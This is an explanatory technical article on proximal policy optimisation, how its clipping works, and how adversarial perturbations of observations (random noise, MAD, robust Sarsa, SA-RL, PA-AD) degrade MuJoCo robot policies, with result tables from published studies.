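# Robustness of proximal policy optimisation to perturbed observations, and the effect of added regularisation terms

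## Policies, observations and penalty terms

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which means that a program uses it to learn to act through trial and error. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and researchers commonly use it to train controllers for simulated robots. PPO makes small improvements to a policy, the rule that turns what the program observes into an action. It keeps these steps small by using a clipped objective, which stops increasing when the policy changes beyond a set range.

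A policy trained with PPO can make a robot walk well and still let it fall when the policy's input shifts slightly, because a sensor is noisy or someone has tampered with the readings. One family of remedies adds terms to the loss that PPO minimises during training. Some of these terms, such as the entropy bonus, predate the problem and serve other purposes, while researchers designed others specifically to counter tampered observations. Judging them requires a few definitions, which a simulated one-legged robot is enough to illustrate.

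### The hopping robot

Hopper is a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, joined by three hinges. The task is to make it hop forwards.

The state is a complete description of the simulated world at one moment. The observation is what the agent (the program that acts) receives, and it may leave things out, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, explains. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It omits how far the robot has travelled, which hardly matters for deciding how to hop. Because so little is missing, papers on this task often use "state" for both, but the distinction matters when someone alters only the observation.

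An action is a set of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The agent chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 point for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus up to 0.003 for large torques. The episode ends if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres, if it leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

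The return is the reward added up over time. A Hopper that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, and one that moved at two metres per second throughout would earn about 3,000. A return of a few hundred or less generally means the robot fell early.

Theory and training mostly use a discounted return, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead (roughly half a second) counts about half as much as one now, and an endless stream of 3 points per step has a discounted return of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. Tables of results usually give the undiscounted total for an episode, so a proved bound on discounted return cannot be compared directly with a measured drop in episode return.

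The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. If V is 300 in mid-hop, and certain torques would make the robot stumble and lower the expected return to 280, those torques have an advantage of −20. PPO makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less probable.

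### From an observation to an action

For tasks like Hopper, PPO normally uses a Gaussian policy. A neural network maps the 11 observed numbers to three mean torques, μ(s), and three standard deviations, σ, give the spread around those means. In OpenAI's implementation of PPO, training adjusts σ directly as a set of free parameters, so the spread does not depend on the observation. To act, the program draws a random number z from a standard normal distribution for each joint and applies the torque μ + σz. If the mean for the foot is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about two thirds of the torques fall between 0.10 and 0.50.

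The policy's spread lets PPO learn about the rewards of neighbouring actions. Without it, the robot would always take the same action in the same state.

After training, that reason disappears, and engineers often set σ to zero and apply the mean alone. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe this as common practice and say that random controllers are undesirable because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested algorithms related to PPO on MuJoCo tasks with an added energy cost. It reports that the performance gap between the random policy and its mean-only version grew with the spread used during training, at least when the noise entered through the actions, as it does in PPO. A paper's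 results therefore depend on which version it evaluates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, plot training curves for the random policies but tabulate final returns for the deterministic ones.

### How far apart two policies' actions are

A change in the observation changes the means the network computes, which shifts the Gaussian over torques. Most theory on this subject starts by measuring that shift.

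In the foot torque example, the mean is 0.30 with the true observation and 0.40 with a slightly wrong one, and the spread is 0.2 in both cases. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event that the torque is below 0.35, the midpoint between the two means. That event has probability 0.599 under the true observation and 0.401 under the wrong one, so the distance is about 0.197. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

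KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities. For two Gaussians with equal spread σ and means a distance d apart, it comes to d²/(2σ²), which here is 0.125. It bounds total variation distance from above through Pinsker's inequality:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25, a little above the true total variation distance of 0.197. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known of the penalties, makes this substitution because total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, while the KL divergence between Gaussians has a simple formula. When each joint has an independent spread, the divergences also add across joints, so a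 shift of 0.1 in all three torques gives a divergence of 0.375.

KL divergence is asymmetric. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.81 in one direction and 0.32 in the other. The two directions give the same value when the standard deviations are equal, as they are if σ does not depend on the observation.

The size of the spread matters a great deal. The mean shifts by 0.1 in every row below.

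| Spread σ | Total variation distance | KL divergence | Bound from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.683 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The bound in the last row is 1, which holds for any two distributions and is therefore uninformative. With no spread, even slightly different torques have total variation distance 1 and infinite KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for deterministic policies by adding artificial Gaussian noise to the action before measuring the distance. Training can make the divergence small either by keeping the means close together or by widening the spread, but a robot that uses only the mean action benefits only from closer means.

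### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbed observation is an input that differs from the true state while the environment is unchanged. If a robot's torso leans by 0.05 radians but the sensor reports 0.08, the policy computes torques for a lean of 0.08, and the simulator applies them to a robot leaning by 0.05. The survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, gives separate worst-case problems for uncertain observations, actions, transitions (how the environment responds) and rewards. A noisy or failing motor changes the action after the policy has chosen it. A heavier leg or a slippery floor changes the environment's response to a correct action. A corrupted reward distorts training but doesn't affect a finished policy, which no longer uses rewards.

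A guarantee for one of these need not hold for another. In Hopper, a false observation can harm the robot only through the torques that the policy computes from it, so the harm is limited if those torques change little when the observation changes. If the robot instead has a heavier leg and perfect sensors, the policy outputs the same torques as before for a given observation, but their effect on the robot is different. Being insensitive to its input does not protect the policy against this change, and might well make it slower to correct itself.

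In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods that aim at robustness and 2 standard ones under 44 configurations of individual disturbances. A PPO variant designed against perturbed observations did best under both perturbed observations and perturbed actions, while a method that varies the robot's physical parameters during training did best under changed dynamics and execution delays. The overlap between observations and actions makes sense, since a false observation affects the robot only by changing its action, but it may not hold in other settings, as they warn that the rankings depend on the task and the exact disturbance. When they combined several disturbances, the same PPO variant fell below half its undisturbed score.

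### Random noise and the worst case

Any claim about perturbed observations needs a limit on the size of the perturbation. This is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any coordinate of the normalised observation may change. Each coordinate is typically normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts heights in metres and speeds in radians per second on the same scale. If the torso height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in training, a budget of 0.075 allows an error of up to 7.5 millimetres.

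Within that budget, random noise sets each coordinate's error by chance, whereas a worst-case perturbation is the allowed error that most reduces this particular policy's return. If a torque responds linearly and equally strongly to all 11 coordinates, an adversary's effect on it is 5.7 times the standard deviation of the random effect, because the adversary can push all 11 the same way while uniform random errors mostly cancel. With 111 coordinates the factor is 18. The adversary can also keep pushing the same way at every step, while independent noise averages out over time.

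A policy that withstands every perturbation within the budget also withstands random noise within that budget, but one that withstands random noise can still fail badly under attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested Hopper policies trained without any defence. The average return was 3,081 with unperturbed observations (the natural return), 2,923 under random noise and 79 under the strongest attack they tried. Testing with sensor noise alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an adversary.

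### The benchmark tasks

Most experiments on this subject use the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running figure, and Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions.

| Task | Numbers observed | Torques | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 |
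| Ant | 111 (27 in newer versions) | 8 | 0.15 |

The two figures for Ant differ because the older version of the software adds contact forces to the observation, according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs such simulations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses the 111-number version. Returns also mean different things in different tasks. HalfCheetah, for example, gives no bonus for staying upright and does not end the episode after a fall, so a policy that runs backwards can score below zero.

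These budgets are conventions. Andam and colleagues say that they keep them so that their results can be compared with earlier work, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for Ant in experiments with a different learning algorithm. Using a single number per task is also a choice. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) instead sets a separate limit for each coordinate and lets these limits change with the state. A real robot might have an excellent height sensor and a poor gyroscope, and a single ε would not describe the error of either. HalfCheetah's budget is three times Walker2d's, so a larger loss on HalfCheetah does not show that its policy is more fragile.

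### What a regularisation term does

Training adjusts the network to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. PPO's loss falls as the policy's estimated performance rises. A regularisation term is a further quantity added to that loss:

total loss = PPO loss + λ × regularisation term

The factor λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 the term has no effect, and as λ grows, training puts more emphasis on making the term small and less on the main objective. A bonus is weighted in the same way but subtracted from the loss, so training makes it large.

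A penalty term can measure how far Hopper's mean torques can move when the observation changes within the budget. A network that ignores its input and always outputs the same three torques reduces this term to zero. False observations cannot mislead it, but the robot falls over almost at once. Only the PPO loss trains the policy to react when the torso tilts. A useful λ is therefore large enough to limit the policy's reaction to observation errors but small enough that the policy still responds to its input. The theory does not determine this value. Andam and colleagues count λ among the most important settings in robust training, and note that researchers usually find it by trying a range of values and then hold it fixed throughout.

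## How PPO's clipped objective works and what it leaves unconstrained

PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect data and updating the policy network on that data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper and six other simulated robots this way. Each round used 2,048 steps of data, so a run of a million steps had about 490 rounds.

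### One round of training

The program first runs the policy and records every observation, torque and reward, along with the probability density the policy gave to each torque.

PPO then estimates the advantage of each action. The true value function is unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 300 from the present state and 302 from the next one, and the robot receives a reward of 3 in between. The step went about 2 points better than predicted (3 + 0.99 × 302 − 300). PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up these differences over the following steps and multiplies each by a further 0.94 for every step ahead.

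After a change to the network's weights, the program recomputes the probability density of the recorded torque given the recorded observation. Dividing this by the old density gives the probability ratio, r. Suppose the old policy had a mean foot torque of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and it drew a torque of 0.50. If the mean rises to 0.34 and the standard deviation stays the same, r is about 1.2.

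PPO then maximises the mean, over the recorded steps, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearest end of that range. In the MuJoCo experiments the program made ten passes over the data in groups of 64 steps, which comes to 320 small adjustments per round. It then threw the data away and started again with the new policy.

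This reuse of data is why the objective needs a limit. Without one, maximising r·A would reward the network for making a good action ten or a hundred times as likely based on one noisy estimate. The simplest policy-gradient methods avoid this by making one adjustment per batch. When Schulman and colleagues used such a method to make several per batch, the policy often changed so much that its performance collapsed.

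The full loss has two more parts:

PPO loss = −(clipped objective) + value weight × (critic's error)² − entropy weight × entropy

The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for spreading its actions more widely. Schulman and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 on Atari video games but left it out on the MuJoCo tasks. The policy and critic were separate networks on the MuJoCo tasks, so the weight on the value loss did not affect the policy. An ordinary PPO policy for a MuJoCo task such as Hopper may therefore have been trained without any regularisation term.

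### Where the gradient vanishes

Take c = 0.2 and an advantage of either 2 or −2.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | r·A | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises r |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers r |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

The gradient is zero when a good action has already become over 20% more likely, or a bad one over 20% less likely. When the policy has moved the wrong way, clipping does not remove the gradient, however far the policy has moved. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, calls this clipping conservative because it applies only where the objective would otherwise improve.

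A policy can easily move the wrong way on one sample, because all samples share the same network weights and an update that suits most of them may make one good action less likely. Without the minimum in the formula, all four gradients in the table would be zero, so nothing would correct such a mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested the objective without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

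### From a trust region to a clip

The idea of limiting each policy change comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and others published in 2015. TRPO maximises the mean of r·A subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Policies within this limit form the trust region, where data from the old policy should still be a fair guide to the new one.

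The theory behind TRPO supports using a penalty. As Wang and colleagues restate it, the new policy's performance is at least its estimated performance minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute advantage. Raising this lower bound at each step therefore guarantees that performance never falls. But with γ = 0.99 the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, and a penalty that large would hardly let the policy change. TRPO instead sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which requires a more complicated calculation using second-order information about the divergence.

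Schulman and colleagues offered two substitutes that need less computation, the clip and an adaptive KL penalty. The penalty version maximises the mean of r·A − β × KL(old, new) and adjusts the weight β after every round. β halves if the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles if it is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, β changes whenever the divergence falls below 0.0067 or rises above 0.015.

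"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with adaptive and fixed KL penalties on seven robot tasks, with three training runs each. Scores were rescaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with a clipping range of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. At their best settings, the adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very negative score on HalfCheetah. With only three runs per task, I would not read much into the difference between 0.82 and 0.74, but the updates clearly needed some limit at those step sizes.

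### Convergence proofs

PPO had been in wide use for four years before *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) claimed the first proof that a clipped version converges to the best policy. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, developed the result. They start from the fact that, for a single sample, maximising the clipped objective has the same gradient as minimising

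|A| × max(0, c − sign(A)·(r − 1))

This is a hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. It falls to zero once an example is on the correct side of a boundary by a margin, here c. PPO in effect classifies actions as ones to make more or less likely, and a mistake in the sign of A matters little if A is close to zero.

Their theorem bounds how far the best policy found in T rounds falls short of the optimum. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, and the clip range changes only the constant factor. The proof requires a finite set of actions and very wide two-layer networks, and it applies to a modified algorithm that first computes an improved target policy and then fits the network to it. It therefore does not cover standard PPO on Hopper, where the torques are continuous.

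More recent proofs deal with the reuse of data. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat the first adjustment in each round as an ordinary policy-gradient step and the rest as biased versions of it. They prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current weights and those that collected the data. For N rounds of K adjustments with step size η, assuming exact gradients, they obtain

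smallest squared gradient ≤ 2Δ/(ηNK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

Here Δ is the gap between the initial return and the best return, and R and G are constants of the problem. Doubling K halves the first term but roughly quadruples the second, so reuse helps only up to a point. A small gradient means training has levelled off, perhaps well short of the best policy. The analysis also assumes finite states and actions, and it drops every sample whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Under that rule the gradient would be zero in all four rows of the table above.

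*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that learns at the same time as the policy. One term in its error bound comes from clipping and is proportional to κ(1 + 1/c)², where c is the clip range and κ limits the average KL divergence between the policy that collected the data and each later policy. Narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises (1 + 1/c)² from 36 to 121, which weakens the guarantee. Su, Liu and colleagues caution that the upper bound can grow without the actual error growing.

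Their theorem assumes the limit κ, which the clip does not enforce. Programmers often approximate it by ending a round early when the measured divergence grows too large. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) has a guarantee for another clipped variant, but the guarantee relies on the clip never becoming active, so it can't show that clipping helps. All these results concern whether training converges when the policy sees true observations, and they don't cover how a trained policy responds to false ones.

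### Ratios outside the range

Ratios can end up outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 even when c = 0.2. At the start of a round all the ratios are 1, so the clip has no effect on the first adjustment, however large it is. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the size of the change therefore depends on the optimiser and its step size. When they trained a simulated human figure, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

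Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper clip limit was 1.2. A sample outside the clip range contributes no gradient, but the gradients of other samples still change the weights they all share. If the overall gradient points in a direction that pushes the clipped sample's ratio outwards, the ratio moves further from the range. They prove this for small enough steps, and found that the condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. Their remedy reverses the slope of the objective outside the range so that the sample's gradient pulls its ratio back, and a test based on the KL divergence determines when this reversal applies.

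Even a ratio of exactly 1 does not guarantee that the old and new policies are similar, because it compares them only at the action taken. Suppose again that the old foot torque had mean 0.30 and spread 0.2, and that the recorded torque was 0.50. A new policy with mean 0.654 and spread 0.1 gives that torque the same density, so r = 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is 7.1. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence has no upper limit in such cases. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for actions that the policy did not sample, whose probabilities can drift freely.

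Clipping would strongly limit policy change if it kept the probability ratio r between 0.8 and 1.2 for every possible action. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is half the average of |r − 1| under the old policy, so it could not exceed 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that even ratios between 0.5 and 2 would be enough to enforce a trust region in total variation distance.

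Successive policies usually stay close in practice. In the well-tuned runs that Engstrom and colleagues measured, the average KL divergence remained small even when individual ratios went outside the clipping range. Schulman and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.02 for the first policy update on Hopper. If the standard deviation stayed the same and the policy changed for only one joint, that would be a shift in the mean of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

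### How much the code matters

Engstrom and colleagues list nine details in the standard PPO program that the original paper barely mentions or omits, including rescaling the rewards, choosing the initial weights in a particular way, lowering the step size during training, and clipping the critic's predictions. To see what these details contribute, they trained at least 80 policies for each average below.

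| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the usual details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, details tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with details taken from PPO | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, implementation details add 371 points to PPO's score and 423 to TRPO's, while switching between the two algorithms changes the score by only 47 points with those details and 99 without them. Much of the advantage that researchers had credited to the clip seems to come from these details.

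The row without clipping is harder to interpret. It nearly matches full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but trails it by 425 points on Walker2d, so clipping may well help there. These results also seem to contradict the 2017 score of −0.39. Step size probably explains part of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each version, and the unclipped version ended up with steps about a fifth as large on Hopper and Walker2d, whereas the 2017 comparison used the same step size throughout. Engstrom and colleagues also didn't test HalfCheetah, the task that had lowered the 2017 average. I think clipping makes large steps usable, and small steps can provide much of the same benefit without it.

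Two robustness methods built on different PPO implementations can differ by several hundred points on Hopper before either adds a penalty, so the fair baseline for a penalty is the same implementation with λ = 0.

### Normalised and clipped observations

Two of the nine details change what a perturbation budget means. The program normalises each coordinate of the observation, then clips the result to a range, usually −10 to 10. Engstrom and colleagues tested only four of the nine details individually, but not these two, so their separate effects on return are unknown.

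Without normalisation, Hopper's usual budget of ε = 0.075 would apply to metres and radians. The adversary could misreport the torso's height by 7.5 centimetres and its lean by 0.075 radians, more than a third of the lean that ends an episode. With normalisation, the physical size of the error depends on how much each coordinate varied in training, which depends on the policy. If one policy's torso height varies half as much as another's, the same ε allows half as large a height error against it. A cautious gait can therefore look more robust partly because it faces a smaller physical error. Researchers could check for this by reporting the standard deviations or by attacking both policies with the same error in physical units, though the second option would give up the convenience of a single ε.

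Clipping the observation matters mainly for gross faults. If a broken sensor reports a value 1,000 standard deviations too high, the network receives 10. If the reading should have been 0, that error is still 133 times Hopper's perturbation budget of 0.075, and an error of 0.075 near the middle of the range is not clipped at all. A narrower range has more effect because it removes small errors in readings well beyond the cut-off. The tuned Hopper policy without PPO's ratio clip used a range of −2.5 to 2.5, so any description of an attack should also state the observation range.

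### One policy at two observations

The probability ratio compares a policy with its predecessor at the same observation. An attack on the observation changes the input but not the policy, and no term in the PPO loss compares a policy's actions at two neighbouring inputs.

For example, a policy might receive one number, s, and draw its action from a Gaussian with mean k·s and standard deviation 0.5, where k = 20. If a round of training leaves this policy unchanged, the ratio is 1 for every action at every observation and the KL divergence between the successive policies is 0, so the clip is inactive and the KL penalty is zero. But shifting the observation by 0.05 moves the mean by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, or two standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is then about 0.68, and the KL divergence is 2.0, a hundred times the divergence in that first round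 on Hopper. With k = 2, the same shift would give a total variation distance of only 0.08, but the ratio would still be 1 and the KL penalty still zero.

PPO can also reach k = 20 through small steps. Suppose k starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 per round. At s = 1, each round moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and about 95% of sampled actions keep a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. k reaches 20 after 380 rounds, well within a run of a million steps. If responding strongly to s earns more reward, training with the PPO loss will encourage it.

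A perfectly enforced clip would not prevent this either. It would keep successive policies within a total variation distance of 0.1 at each observation, but the distance between the policy's responses to two neighbouring observations could still grow by up to 0.2 per round. After five rounds, the clip would allow any distance up to the maximum of 1.

Andam and colleagues' bounds on how much return an attack can remove have separate terms for the two comparisons. One term contains the distance between the current policy's actions at the true observation and at the worst allowed perturbed observation. Another contains the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, which is needed only because the data are slightly out of date. PPO keeps this second distance small as a by-product of making small policy updates, but limiting the response to a perturbed observation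 requires a separate penalty.

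## How observations are perturbed and robustness is scored

In the one-number example, the slope k alone determined how far a false observation could move the action. A policy network for Hopper has 11 inputs and thousands of weights, and no single weight determines this. Researchers therefore test trained policies by searching for harmful observations, and the result depends heavily on how they search.

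Most PPO studies use some or all of six perturbations. In all six, the attacker sees the true state s at every step and gives the policy a false observation ŝ within the perturbation budget ε.

### Six ways to choose the false observation

Random noise has no objective. It draws each coordinate's error uniformly between −ε and ε.

The critic attack uses the critic that PPO trained alongside the policy. It changes ŝ in small steps that lower the predicted value V(ŝ), while keeping ŝ within the budget. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that lowering V(ŝ) may not harm the robot, because V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in state ŝ. The robot is still in s, and the harm depends on the torques that the policy computes from ŝ. For example, a reading that Hopper is leaning badly has a low value, but the policy might respond to it with a harmless correction. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure,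 their plain PPO policy averaged 5,271 without perturbation and 5,495 under the critic attack. The attack also fails if the critic is poorly trained.

Maximal action difference (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, needs no critic. It looks for the ŝ that maximises the KL divergence between the action distributions at s and at ŝ. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread this is

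½ × sum over joints of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

The search can't start from s, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

MAD finds the largest change in the action, which may not be the most harmful one. Suppose the correct foot torque is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the attacker can move the mean up to 0.42 or down to 0.20. The KL divergences are 0.18 and 0.125, so MAD selects 0.42, even if only the lower torque would make the robot stumble. MAD also maximises the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues' penalty keeps small, so it is a poor test on its own for policies trained with that penalty.

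Robust Sarsa (RS), also from the 2020 paper, estimates the harm directly. The attacker runs the policy and records each state, action and reward with the next state and action (the initials spell Sarsa). It then trains a network Q to minimise

sum of [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + w × sum of max (Q(s, â) − Q(s, a))²

The first part fits Q to the recorded rewards. In the second part, â ranges over actions close to a, for example within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight. This part removes sudden jumps in Q, which would otherwise give the attacker a misleading gradient. Once Q is trained, the attacker changes ŝ to lower Q(s, μ(ŝ)), the value of taking the misled action in the true state. An earlier attack used the false observation in both places, as Q(ŝ, μ(ŝ)), and Zhang and colleagues found that the attack was more successful with the true state in Q.

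Q measures the return if the policy sees true observations from the next step onwards. Robust Sarsa therefore picks the worst mistake at each step without planning a sequence of them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic. In its example, a myopic attacker keeps the agent from its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker leads it step by step into a trap.

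SA-RL learns to plan by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, start from the fact that a fixed policy and its simulator together form an ordinary decision process for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is −r whenever the policy earns r. The next state follows with probability

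p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = sum over actions a of π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the policy and p describes the simulator. The best strategy in this process is exactly the worst-case adversary. In practice a second neural network learns the perturbation, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds, and they put "optimal" in quotation marks for that reason.

They also tested the idea on a small grid, where the agent followed an optimal route computed without a neural network. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by one cell made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. So a policy can be fragile even without a neural network whose irregularities an attacker could exploit.

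SA-RL has to learn one output per observed number, which means 11 on Hopper and 111 on the older version of Ant. Sun and colleagues designed Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD) to make this easier. Since a false observation does harm only through the resulting actions, an attacker can first decide how the actions should change and then look for an observation that causes that change. In PA-AD, a program called the director learns by reinforcement learning to propose a direction for the change, such as less torque at the foot and more at the thigh. A second program, the actor, then finds the observation within the budget that pushes the policy furthest in that direction.

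Ant has 8 torques, so specifying a direction for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread takes 8 numbers instead of 111. Sun and colleagues prove that, in finite decision processes, at least one worst-case adversary always pushes as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. The director therefore does not need to consider smaller pushes.

The attacks differ in what the attacker needs and how much work it must do. The training lengths below are those Andam and colleagues used.

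| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training for each policy | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The budget | None | A random draw |
| Critic | PPO's critic | None | Several gradient steps |
| MAD | The policy network | None | Several gradient steps |
| Robust Sarsa | The policy network and recorded runs with rewards | 0.2 to 1 million steps | Several gradient steps |
| SA-RL | The ability to run the policy and see states and rewards | 2 million steps | One network evaluation |
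| PA-AD | The policy network, states and rewards | 2 million steps | One network evaluation and a search |

SA-RL is the only learned attack here that works without access to the policy's weights. An attacker who could run a robot's controller many times, but not read its weights, could in principle still train an SA-RL attack against it.

### The same policies under each attack

Li and colleagues applied all six perturbations to their undefended policies, on Hopper and three other tasks. These are the average returns at the usual budgets:

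| Task | Natural | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | PA-AD | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 823 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 336 | 719 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −69 | −213 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −3,107 | −1,398 |

On Hopper, random noise reduces the natural return by 5%, MAD by 43%, robust Sarsa by 75% and SA-RL by 97%. On Walker2d, random noise, the critic attack and MAD each reduce it by 3% or less, while PA-AD reduces it by 93%, so someone who ran only the first three tests would call an undefended policy robust. The 2020 results of Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern on Walker2d, where their plain PPO policy scored 4,620 without perturbation, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under robust Sarsa.

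No attack is the strongest on every task. SA-RL did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d and Ant. In theory, both would find the worst case if trained perfectly, so the gap on Hopper, where the agent scored 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD, probably reflects how well each attacker trained. PA-AD's lead on Ant fits the argument that it is easier for an attacker to learn to output 8 numbers than 111.

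The stronger attacks also cause different kinds of failure. A Hopper return of 79 means the robot fell almost at once, and because a fall ends the episode, the return can't drop much further. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that the robust Sarsa attack made the robots stop moving, which left a small positive return, while SA-RL made them run backwards, which earned a large negative one. Li and colleagues' figure of −3,107 for Ant is therefore much worse than the score of a robot that stops moving.

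Conclusions about robustness can also become outdated. The strongest attack in the 2020 paper combined robust Sarsa with MAD and reduced plain PPO's score on Hopper to 734, which seemed severe before SA-RL existed.

### Scores based on attacks

Besides the natural return, the main score is the worst attacked return, which is the lowest average return over all the attacks tried. For the four tasks above it is 79, 336, −213 and −3,107. A better attacker might lower the return further, so this score is an upper estimate of the true worst case. Adding an attack to the test can lower the score but never raise it, so it is unfair to directly compare the score of a policy tested against three attacks with that of one tested against six.

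Relative loss expresses the damage as a share of the natural return:

relative loss = (natural return − attacked return) / natural return

The drop in return under attack, as a percentage of the unattacked return, is 97% for Hopper and 158% for Ant. Ant's figure exceeds 100% because its return under attack is negative. Li and colleagues report the same quantity with a minus sign.

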